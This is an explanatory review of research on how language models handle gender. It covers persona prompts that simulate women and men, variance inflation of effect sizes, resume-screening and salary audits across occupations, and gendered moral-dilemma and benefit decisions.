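A model learns from text whose authors rarely identify themselves. Women who write about immigration, for example, rarely begin by saying they are women, and when the word "woman" appears, the writer may well be a man. A persona prompt might therefore lead the model to reproduce what others write about women instead of what women write.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested whether persona prompts can stand in for groups of people, using 3,200 participants and 16 identities based on gender, race, age and disability. Participants answered questions either as themselves or as they imagined someone from another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered in the same roles, with 100 responses per identity and question. The researchers used six measures of wording and meaning to see whether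 the models' answers were closer to those of the group's members or those of the imitators.

On two political questions, models playing women were significantly closer to the imitators in 26 of 48 comparisons. This is moderate evidence, because the six measures were applied to the same answers and the comparisons are therefore not independent. The pattern was stronger for some other identities. When asked what it is like to be a member of their group in America, models playing White people were closer to the imitators in 23 of 24 comparisons, and models playing nonbinary people in 16 of 24. The pattern did not appear in tasks where identity made little difference, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

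Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that, for nearly every group, the models' answers varied less than those of human members. They sorted each answer into one of five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three of them. When they raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, it became incoherent, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's. Using names such as "Darnell Pierre" in the prompts brought the answers for Black women and men closer to what members of those groups wrote, but helped less for White personas.

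These were 2023 models, and newer post-training might change how models answer when given a persona. In one example from *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), a real man born in the 1970s agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. The model playing him strongly disagreed, explaining that he valued education equally for both.

Comparing personas with real members of a group is the most direct test, but the best recent attempt provides little evidence about gender. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) used annotators (people who label texts for research) from six groups that differed in age and ethnicity. Three models judged the sentiment of sentences and answered common-sense questions, with and without a matching persona. The persona had very little effect on how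 well a model's labels matched the group's, and it worsened the match with older Black annotators, especially in two of the models.

The same researchers also had the models label posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They compared the labels from personas that differed only in gender, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.85 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.84 for Mistral Medium and 0.66 for Qwen3-32B, so the gender cue changed few labels in the first two models. Some of the disagreement in Qwen3-32B may be random variation between runs.

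People can recognise when a model has been prompted to act masculine or feminine. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 US adults each hold five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. A prompt told the model how to behave on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), and the participants, who knew they were talking to an AI, rated it on the same scale. Models told to act more feminine were rated as more feminine, although those given the extreme settings seemed milder than instructed. Models told to be neither masculine nor feminine were rated 2.73 on average, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint.

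In the transcripts, "feminine" models wrote longer replies with words such as "aww" and "sweetie", while "masculine" models wrote short, direct replies. When the model had a masculine instruction, chats about sport seemed more masculine than chats about relationships. One participant, a woman, took football as a sign of masculinity, then remembered that she had watched a game the day before.

These results show that models and people share expectations about how women and men talk, but they are not evidence that women talk that way. The experiment had no human chat partners, and telling a model to act "very feminine" is a more open request for the stereotype than telling it "You are a woman." A persona can be convincing because it matches what people believe about women, even if it resembles few actual women.

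### How lost variety inflates a gap

When a simulation has too little variety, a tiny gender gap can look large. Suppose that women make 0.2 more safe choices than men on Holt and Laury's lottery list, and that a model reproduces this gap exactly. The standard deviation within each gender is 1.8 among people, but only 0.3 among the model's runs. The effect sizes are then

$$d_{\text{people}} = \frac{0.2}{1.8} \approx 0.11 \qquad d_{\text{model}} = \frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.67$$

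With equal numbers of women and men, gender explains $d^2/(d^2+4)$ of the total variation in choices. The rest of this table follows from that formula and those in earlier sections.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in safe choices | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Effect size ($d$) | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Chance that a random woman is more cautious than a random man | 53% | 68% |
| Share of variation that gender explains | 0.3% | 10% |
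| People or runs of each gender needed to detect the gap | About 1,270 | About 36 |

The average woman and man are equally far apart in both columns, but a reader who saw only the effect sizes would conclude that the model exaggerates the human difference sixfold. A lower temperature could also raise the model's $d$ even if the gap stayed the same, because it narrows the spread between runs. It is safer to report the gap in its original units or divide it by the human standard deviation.

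Some real examples are almost as extreme as the invented one. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), the standard deviation of simulated answers to the World Values Survey was 23–24% of the human figure, which would multiply an effect size by about four. The share was larger for Claude Opus 5.5's survey answers in the study by Park and colleagues, at 70% when the model had demographic details and 87% when it had interviews and surveys.

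Lost variety probably explains only part of the inflation in effects. Park and colleagues also ran five social science experiments on people and on simulations of them. Simulations based on demographics typically overstated the effects by a factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and surveys by 4.9. Keeping only 70% of the standard deviation would alone inflate effects by a factor of 1.4, so the simulated people probably also reacted more strongly than the real ones. In one experiment, the effect was not significant in people ($d = 0.04$) but was significant in the demographic simulation ($d = 0.23$). *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites earlier research in which 68–83% of effects that were absent in people became significant in synthetic data.

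### Too much between groups, too little within them

Simulated answers can vary nearly as much overall as real people's, even when the variation comes from the wrong sources. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, based personas on 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey. Each persona included 31 details, such as gender, age, country and personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions as these personas, on topics such as trust, immigration and climate change. This table shows where the variance in the answers came from, with the total for real people set to 1.

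| | Explained by the persona's details | Not explained by them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Although the total variation in Gemini's answers looks reasonable, its simulated people differed from those with other profiles about three times as much as real people do, and from those with the same profile about a third as much. Running the same persona again doesn't restore the missing variation within a profile. When GPT-5-mini answered repeatedly as the same persona, its answers varied only 12% as much as the part of people's answers that the persona could not explain.

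These figures combine all 31 details, and personal values accounted for more than half of what was predictable in both models, so they don't measure how much the models exaggerated gender. The most striking figures in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) don't measure this either, because they are about political views. Those views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. A gender cue could have a weaker effect than a party label.

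### What one word leaves out

The prompt "You are a woman" gives no age, class or country. A sample of real women includes students, pensioners, cleaners and surgeons, while the model has to supply these details from whatever its training makes likely. The missing details can matter a lot. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, cited by Suchecki and Florès, found that adding a country to the persona raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

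The human gender gap also varies with country and age, so a persona that has neither has no single human benchmark.

Gender also combines with other traits in ways that a single word can't convey. A Black woman's experience can't be worked out by adding what Black people share to what women share. In the self-descriptions that Lutz and colleagues collected, typical words for Black women included "strength" and "resilience", and those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", so the models stereotyped each group differently.

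Swapping "woman" and "man" in a prompt leaves out nonbinary people. When models answer as a nonbinary person, they tend to talk about being nonbinary. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, as if this were the same for everyone, while real nonbinary participants described more complicated experiences with pronouns.

Adding details to a persona only partly solves the problem. Details that a model invents may introduce new errors. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that more model-written detail skewed the simulated opinions further, and one set of such personas produced a Democratic sweep in a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election. Details from real people are safer, but they don't give a model knowledge it lacks. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions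 in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), models playing Bangladeshis of different genders, religions and parties answered culturally specific questions worse than real people did.

Researchers also have to choose what to hold constant across personas. If women in a country earn less than men, part of the gender gap in risk-taking may come from income. A researcher who gives female and male personas the same income removes that part, and should compare the result with a human study that controls for income.

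### Why matching averages is not enough

Suppose that in a dictator game, 60% of women give half the money and 40% give nothing, while 52% of men give half and 48% give nothing. Women then give 30% on average and men 26%. A model that always gives 30% when prompted as a woman and 26% when prompted as a man matches both averages, but nobody in either group gives those amounts. A charity that used the model to estimate how many women give nothing would get zero instead of 40%.

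The same thing happens in real simulations. Suchecki and Florès estimated the typical human answer for each profile. Gemini's answers correlated with this estimate at 0.59, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers, so by this measure the model was more typical of each group than its members were. Gemini's answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the particular person behind each profile.

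Someone who studies a gender gap needs only the averages for women and men, but a persona prompt has to get those averages right on questions where nobody yet knows the answer. Published results for famous games may be in a model's training text, and *Distribution-First Population Simulation* cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which controlled for this. Human gender gaps also change from task to task, so a match in the dictator game is weak evidence of a match in the trust game.

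A simulation should also beat a simpler method. Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared four models with a lookup table that gave the most common answer among people with the same demographic details. For questions about US attitudes, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers, and no model did better. For questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points worse than the table. The models were much better at reproducing the overall spread of answers, particularly when the prompt asked for a probability for each option instead of a single answer.

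### Uses that remain defensible

Persona prompts are well suited to auditing the model itself. If a model invests less when told that it is a woman, the result describes the model's behaviour regardless of how real women invest, and it matters to anyone who sells a chatbot with a female persona. The audit needs several wordings, names and scenarios, and a placebo change or harmless rewording for comparison. Researchers need human data only to claim that the gap mirrors women's behaviour or people's beliefs about it.

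Simulated samples are also reasonable for piloting a study, where they may reveal a confusing question, a missing answer option or a mistake in the analysis code before anyone pays participants. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) recommends a simulation as a first screening, followed by a human pilot and then a full human study for any substantive conclusion. It rules out using simulated samples to make decisions about real individuals or as the only evidence for testing a hypothesis.

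Persona simulations have been suggested as a way to plan sample sizes, but this is risky for studies of gender gaps. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If a simulation overstates an effect by a factor of 8.2, as the demographic personas of Park and colleagues typically did, the planned study will have about one sixty-seventh of the participants it needs. An estimate from earlier human studies is a better basis for planning.

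Using personas to estimate an unknown gender gap would require much stronger validation. Researchers would have to collect answers from women and men on similar questions, set some aside while designing the prompts, and check the size of the gap and the spread within each gender against a simple statistical model. With that much human data, the simulation may add little. In the study by Park and colleagues, a conventional statistical method trained on other participants' answers matched 72.6% of survey responses, almost the same share as Claude Opus 5.5 with two-hour interviews and surveys.

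## Do models that screen job applicants reproduce the gender pattern of each occupation?

Several audits have found that models favour women for female-dominated jobs and men for male-dominated jobs, as human employers tend to. The gaps are usually small. Other audits have found that models favour women overall, and differences in test methods explain part of the disagreement.

### How a résumé audit works

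A résumé audit applies a gender swap to job applications, often by changing only the first name. Economists first did this by sending fictitious applications to real employers and counting the replies. To audit a model, the researcher puts each application into a prompt and asks the model for a score, a choice between candidates or a salary.

Studies of real employers have disagreed about which gender has the advantage. Galos and Coppock found a slight advantage for women on average, but being a woman lowered an applicant's chances in male-dominated occupations and raised them in female-dominated ones. The male-dominated occupations also tended to pay more, so employers who seem even-handed overall can still keep women out of better-paid work.

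Companies differ in a similar way. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications. They found no significant average gap between women and men in how often employers replied, but some companies favoured men and others women. The gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies.

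For a model to mirror human employers, then, its gap should change direction with the share of women in the occupation.

### When a model writes the résumé

The most detailed test of this question is *Automating inequality?*, which a team at Bocconi University published in PNAS in November 2026. The team studied both résumé writing and screening because, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) explains, an applicant may now use a model to write a résumé that an employer's model then screens.

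The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, according to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*. The models generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The prompts varied only the applicant's gender.

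The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, and trained a separate program to predict whether each résumé was for a woman or a man. It was right 81% of the time, while chance would give about 50%. Random variation in wording can't explain this, because it would be unrelated to gender. But a résumé can be recognisable as a woman's without being less impressive, so the effect on hiring needs a separate test.

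A model given little information about an applicant has to invent the details, which leaves more room for stereotypes. Stanford University (2025) quotes the researcher Douglas Guilbeault as saying that, with résumés for construction jobs, a model may emphasise whether the applicant can fix things and so draw on the stereotype that men are better at this. The Bocconi results fit this explanation, because the résumés for women and men became more alike when the prompt included detailed information about education and experience.

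### When a model reads it

A woman might get a lower score because the model knows she is a woman or because her résumé has different wording. To separate the two, a researcher can submit a résumé written for a woman under a male label, and the reverse. Let $S(w, g)$ be the average score of résumés written for gender $w$ and submitted as gender $g$. The total gap is then

$$S(F,F) - S(M,M) = \underbrace{[S(F,F) - S(F,M)]}_{\text{label}} + \underbrace{[S(F,M) - S(M,M)]}_{\text{wording}}$$

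Suppose a model gives a man's résumé a score of 75 when it is labeled as a man's. It gives a woman's résumé 74 when it is labeled as a man's and 73 when it is labeled as a woman's. The woman's score is one point lower because of the résumé's wording and another point lower because of the label.

Antipov reports that in the Bocconi study, women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they are less than 10% of the workforce, and higher by about the same amount where they are more than 80%. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero. When the team simulated a first selection of candidates, women's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's in the occupations with the fewest women.

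These gaps run in the same direction as those Galos and Coppock found among human employers. The team also registered the project in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to choose a flattering analysis. But the public part of the registration, Elass (2024), *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, lists only gender differences in the résumés and in screening rates as the main outcomes. It doesn't specify how the team would group occupations, and the full analysis plan is not public. The team may therefore have chosen the 10% and 80% boundaries after seeing the data, which could make the gaps look somewhat larger than other boundaries would.

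### How opposite gaps cancel out

A model can treat women and men differently in every job and still have an average gender gap of zero. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for each of two jobs.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Gap for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer | 50% | 45% | −5 points |
| Nursery teacher | 45% | 50% | +5 points |
| Both jobs together | 47.5% | 47.5% | 0 |

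The average depends on which jobs the researcher includes. Adding a second male-dominated job with the same 5-point penalty for women would change it to −1.7 points, while adding a second female-dominated job instead would change it to +1.7. Two researchers who chose different jobs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, even if neither made a mistake.

More realistic numbers of applicants don't reveal the problem either. If 900 men and 100 women apply to be roofers, and 100 men and 900 women apply to be nursery teachers, the overall pass rate is 49.5% for both men and women. If roofers earn more, the model still makes it harder for women to get the better-paid job.

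Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, thinks such cancellation explains why earlier audits contradicted one another. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), he argues that auditors should check each occupation separately, because a system can look fair on average across occupations without being fair in any of them.

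It helps to split a model's gap into an overall tilt and an occupational pattern. If $w_o$ is the share of women in occupation $o$, a simple version is

$$\Delta_o = a + b\,(w_o - 0.5)$$

Here $a$ is the gap in an occupation that is half women, and $b$ measures how fast the gap moves in women's favour as their share rises. If women make up about 5% of the workers in the first group of occupations and 90% in the second, the Bocconi results give rough estimates of 6.4% for $b$ and 0.2% for $a$. Each additional 10 points in the share of women would raise women's scores by about 0.6% relative to men's.

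An overall preference for one gender can hide the pattern. If a model had the same $b$ but favoured women by an extra 3% in every occupation, women would score 0.3% higher than men in the most male-dominated occupations and 5.7% higher in the most female-dominated ones. Someone who checked only which gender scored higher would conclude that occupation didn't matter.

### Small gaps at a cut-off

A small gap in scores can matter a lot when an employer interviews only applicants above a certain score. Suppose men score 70 out of 100 on average and women 68, a gap of about 3%, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

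| Score needed | Men who pass | Women who pass | Gap | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 8.0 points | 85% |
| 80 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 4.4 points | 73% |
| 90 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.9 points | 61% |

As the employer becomes more selective, the gap between men's and women's pass rates shrinks in percentage points, but women's relative disadvantage grows. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a group's pass rate is a warning sign of discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. The same two-point score gap passes this test at a cut-off of 69 but fails it at 80.

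This also makes the 4.8-point gap in the Bocconi simulation hard to judge without the overall pass rate. If 50% of men passed, 45.2% of women would, implying an effect size of only about 0.12. If 10% of men passed, 5.2% of women would, little more than half the men's rate.

The Bocconi figure of 4.8 points is not trivial compared with human discrimination. It is nearly twice the standard deviation of 2.7 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found between companies. The comparison is rough because passing a simulated selection is not the same as getting a reply from an employer, and because the Bocconi figure comes only from the occupations with the fewest women, where the penalty should be greatest.

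How many employers use the same model also matters. A woman turned down by a company that favours men might do better at the next one, but if both companies use the same model, she could face the same penalty twice. Carrasco Farré worries less about the size of the gap than about models applying it automatically to thousands or even millions of people.

However, employers who screen applicants without models still face stereotyping by human recruiters. *Your resume is your gatekeeper* (Pisanelli, 2022) presents automated screening as a way to reduce gender gaps in hiring, following a field study of recruiters' stereotypes.

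### Suggested salaries

The Bocconi team also asked the models to recommend a salary. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6% less for women than for men with comparable details. Antipov puts the difference at about \$79 on a monthly salary of \$5,000, or nearly \$950 a year. The difference could reach about \$186 a month, or 3.7%, in occupations with the largest real pay gaps between women and men.

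Unlike the gap in scores, the gap in pay did not cancel out across occupations. A model could therefore favour each gender equally often in its suitability scores and still recommend lower pay for women.

Carrasco Farré notes that the average difference is far smaller than the real pay gap. The two gaps are not quite comparable, because part of the real one comes from women and men working different jobs or hours, while the models were given similar applicants for the same job. A better human benchmark would be the gap in what employers offer women and men with the same record.

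Such recommendations could affect applicants as well as employers, since a woman who asks a model what she should earn might request less than a man would.

### Audits in other countries

Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested automated screening in Mexico with more than 14,000 artificial CVs and found an occupational pattern broadly similar to that in the US. One exception was chief financial officer, where women had the advantage even though men hold most of these posts. The share of women in an occupation is therefore not enough to predict a model's gender gap. The differences in scores were small but could affect who made the shortlist.

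Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) took 332,044 real job advertisements from India and asked several mid-sized open models whether a woman or an equally qualified man should get an interview for each job. Most models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. The models recommended women less often in male-dominated occupations, such as construction, and more often in female-dominated ones, such as personal care.

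The models differed widely, with one recommending the woman for 1.4% of the advertisements and another for 87.3%. This gap is far larger than the gap in women's chances between male-dominated and female-dominated occupations in the Bocconi study. But the prompt included no résumés to compare, so a model with even a slight preference could have applied it to almost every advertisement. The range therefore shows how differently the models break a tie, and probably exaggerates how differently they would treat real applicants.

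### Audits that find an advantage for women

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. They converted the scores into chances of being hired. Compared with white men's chances, white women's were 1.4 percentage points higher, Black women's were 1.7 points higher, and Black men's were 1.4 points lower, according to VoxDev's *AI in hiring* (2025).

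The advantage of being a woman therefore depended on race. It was 1.4 points among white applicants but 3.1 points among Black applicants, because Black men did so badly. An audit that used only white-sounding names would have found less than half the gender gap of an audit that used only Black-sounding names.

David Rozado also found an overall preference for women in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. All 22 models he tested chose women more often than men when given a job description and a matched pair of CVs. They chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,000 decisions, according to Newsweek's *AI hiring favors women over equally qualified men, study finds*.

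Most of the models also favoured the candidate listed first, and this effect was larger. They chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time. Since each gender came first equally often, the two percentages imply the following rates.

| | Chosen when listed first | Chosen when listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 70% | 43% |
| Man | 57% | 30% |

The models therefore chose a man listed first over a woman listed second more than half the time, even though they generally favored women. If an employer listed candidates alphabetically, the models would give people whose names begin with A a larger advantage than they gave women.

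In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported a similar "reverse" gender bias against men in résumé scores. They suggested that developers had overcorrected for the better-known bias against women. Overcorrection would also fit the excess of female characters in the stories that Chen and colleagues collected.

Not all older systems leaned this way. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used over 500 résumés and nine occupations to test models that convert texts into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how close their numbers are to the job description's. According to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, some of these models discriminated significantly by gender and race, and Black men fared especially badly. These models don't write answers, so the results are weak evidence of how a chatbot would judge the same résumés.

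### Why the results differ

The choice of occupations can explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. A sample with many female-dominated jobs would make a model appear to favour women overall. But Rozado's study covered 70 professions, and a set that broad is unlikely to contain a high enough share of female-dominated jobs to explain on its own why all 22 models favoured women. An overall tilt towards women is more plausible. A model could have both this tilt and an occupational pattern if it favoured women in every job but most strongly in nursing.

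The way gender is signalled also matters, and stating it explicitly can help women in one experiment and hurt them in another. When the Bocconi team signalled gender with names instead of stating it, five of the six models still recommended less pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps. Antipov reports that GPT 5.4 did the opposite. In Rozado's study, adding an explicit gender field to the CVs strengthened the preference for women.

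The Indian study shows large differences between models. In December 2024, the Bocconi project's *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading models discriminated against women, particularly in male-dominated occupations. By the time the study appeared in PNAS, the average gap was close to zero. This change doesn't fit the explanation that older models favoured women and newer ones no longer do. The cause is uncertain because the team may have changed the models, the occupations or both.

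Two differences in method seem more important, one of which is the answer format. The models Rozado tested favoured women when they had to choose between two CVs. When they rated CVs one at a time, they hardly favoured women at all, a result close to the Bocconi average. The format can't explain the whole disagreement, because An and colleagues used individual scores and still found a small advantage for women.

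The other difference is who wrote the résumés. An and colleagues and Rozado changed the applicant's identity but kept the rest of the résumé the same, so they measured only the effect of that change. The models in the Bocconi study also read résumés in which other models had described women and men differently. In their 2024 results, Elass and colleagues found a stronger bias against women when models both wrote and screened the applications, an increase that an audit of otherwise identical résumés would miss.

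| Audit | How the models judged | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Bocconi study | Scored model-written résumés | Average gap near zero, with opposite gaps by occupation |
| Cruz and colleagues | Scored artificial CVs | Small gaps that varied by occupation |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Chose between a woman and a man for each advertisement | Most models favoured men, with large differences between models |
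| An and colleagues | Scored résumés with randomly assigned identities | Women favoured by 1.4 to 3.1 points |
| *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* | Chose between two CVs | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |

Every pair of these audits differs in more than one respect. *Minimal But Conditional* points out that most audits test a single condition, which makes their results hard to interpret together. A researcher could settle much of the disagreement by giving the same models the same résumés for the same occupations and varying the gender cue and the answer format separately.

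### Telling a model to be fair

Telling the model to ignore gender barely changed the results in the Bocconi study. One possible reason is that a model that scores one résumé at a time can't compare its score with the one it would have given a man with the same résumé. If the applicant's gender has changed how the model interprets her experience, an instruction to be neutral doesn't specify how large a correction to make.

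Telling the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, Carrasco Farré notes, which is over seven times the 2.7% penalty the instruction might be meant to offset. The increase came regardless of occupation, so it would add to women's existing advantage in female-dominated jobs. In Carrasco Farré's experience, many companies rely on this kind of instruction to correct bias.

More detailed information about applicants made the résumés less stereotyped, but the models still scored women and men differently.

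Removing gender from the application is more promising. The Manhattan Institute recommends hiding demographic information. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose women and men equally often, though those CVs contained no gendered wording. Hiding the name may not be enough if a model has written the résumé, because the Bocconi team's program could still identify the applicant's gender in about four out of five cases.

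## Do other judgements about women and men follow human patterns?

When models treat women and men differently in moral dilemmas, they protect the woman, as people tend to, but some favour her much more than people do on similar scales. In decisions about loans, visas and other benefits, most models give women a slight advantage, which is harder to explain as a copy of human protectiveness.

### How people weigh harm to women and men

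In the footbridge dilemma, pushing a bystander off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing several people. FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Chivalry*, asked 50 Americans whether they would push a man or a woman, and 88% chose the man. They then asked 152 others to rate, on a ten-point scale, how willing they would be to push a single bystander. Willingness averaged 3.3 for a man and 3.0 for a woman, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation that could easily be due to chance. It averaged 4.3 for a "person" of unstated gender, which accounts for most of the variation between the three versions.

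These results are compatible because a forced choice can turn a weak preference into a lopsided result. People who are only slightly more reluctant to push a woman will still pick the man whenever they have to choose.

In an experiment with real consequences, FeldmanHall and colleagues also gave 57 British volunteers £20 each. In each of 20 trials, volunteers could spend up to £1 to reduce an electric shock to someone they watched on video. They kept an average of £12.54 when that person was a man and £8.76 when it was a woman (d = 0.82). This effect is large, but the videos showed only one man and one woman, so other differences between the two may have contributed. In follow-up surveys, people said that society considers it worse to harm a woman, but they found the thought of harming a man just as upsetting. The researchers therefore attribute the gap to social norms, which a model could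 learn from text.

In *Worth the Risk?*, Graso, Reynolds and Aquino (2023) found a similar pattern for milder harm. Participants read about a workplace programme that reduced mistreatment but left some employees worse off. Support for the programme averaged 4.51 on a seven-point scale when those employees were men and 3.94 when they were women (d = 0.39). The gap came from female participants, whose support averaged 4.64 when men were worse off and 3.10 when women were. Male participants showed almost no difference.

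### Ten models and one dilemma

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models from nine vendors whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The models answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), 50 times for each of the four combinations of act and gender. Public debate links abuse to violence against women much more than it does torture. A general tendency to protect women should therefore produce a gap between the ratings for women and men for both acts, while a reaction to that debate should produce one mainly for abuse.

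| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
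| Llama 4 Scout, Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Every significant gender gap favoured the woman. Across the ten models, the average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. GPT-5.5's answers are consistent with a general protectiveness towards women, since its gap was more than four points for both acts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers are not, because it fully accepted torturing a woman but almost always rejected abusing one.

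Three models gave the same rating every time, always at one end of the scale, where a small preference could not show.

The averages also don't fully describe the models' answers. The spread of Gemini's ratings for abusing a woman implies that nearly all were 1 or 7, so the average of 4.87 doesn't reflect a moderate view. Gemini and Claude Fable 5 sometimes refused to answer, but only when the victim was a woman, and Bolzoni and Capraro left these refusals out of the averages. Fable refused 16 of the 50 requests about abusing a woman. Counting each refusal as a 1 would increase its gap for abuse from 0.27 points to about 1.5.

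### Does the gap survive other wordings?

Sampling noise can't explain GPT-5.5's gap of five points, but the experiment used only one wording, so the gap may not be as large in a dilemma about a hijacked plane. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating rose by more than five points when "abuse" became "torture", so changing a single word can matter as much as changing the victim's gender. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tests a broader set of 550 sentences in 27 variants of gender and pronoun, and finds that these changes alone shift models' judgements of fairness.

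*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) repeated the dilemma with more variations. It tested six decision models, which are language models built to answer fixed-choice questions for other software and return a probability for each option. One was Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe AI, and the other five were open. The study asked all six to rate insulting, harassing, abusing and torturing a woman or a man, in ten wordings and with the scale listed in both directions. The five stakes were the apocalypse, a pandemic, hostages, a bomb and a kidnapped child.

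The average rating was higher for harming a man in all 120 combinations of model, act and stake. These combinations are not independent, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the direction of the gap depends on one odd sentence. The size of the gap varied more. For abuse, it ranged from 0.27 points in the model d1 to 1.44 in Jev, averaged over the five stakes. These gaps are much closer than GPT-5.5's to the half-point gap that Graso and colleagues found in people, although the questions differ. In four of the six models, the gap was at least as large for torture as for abuse, so models do not generally share Claude Sonnet 4.6's special reaction to abuse.

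### Guessing a child's gender

A model that protects women in dilemmas may not show a consistent bias in other judgements. Bolzoni and Capraro also gave the ten models short phrases spelled as a child might spell them, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and asked them to imagine the writer. They measured how often each model imagined a writer whose gender went against the stereotype, counting a nonbinary writer as half a case.

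Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed "masculine" phrases to girls more often than "feminine" phrases to boys. For Mistral, the rates were 39% and 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 showed the opposite pattern. Gemini went against the stereotype for 31% of feminine phrases and only 1% of masculine ones. The other five models showed no significant difference.

With ten models tested, some of these differences could be due to chance. Only those for Mistral and Gemini would remain significant after a Holm correction, and they go in opposite directions. But all ten models followed the stereotype most of the time for both kinds of phrase, and differed mainly in which gender they made more exceptions for.

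### Loans, visas and transplants

Havinga also gave the six decision models 70 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, a visa or a kidney transplant. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. Each decision was repeated for people of nine ages, five races and three genders, which produced 3,150 gender swaps between a woman and a man.

Five models gave "yes" a significantly higher probability for women than for men, by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. A shift of 0.10 would raise a probability of 50% to 52.5%. The same models favoured nonbinary people over men by up to 0.21. In d1, the difference between women and men could have been due to chance.

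The gender swap changed the most likely answer in 1% to 3.5% of pairs, which is about the rate such a small shift should produce. A shift of 0.10 changes a decision only if the man's probability is between 47.5% and 50%. If the men's probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 2.5% of them would fall in that range.

Jev changed its answer in 1.4% of identical requests, so some of its flips are noise. The five open models repeated their answers exactly, but Havinga did not compare the gender swap with a harmless rewording, so some of their flips may be due to the change in wording rather than gender. The consistent direction across the 70 decisions is better evidence of a gender effect.

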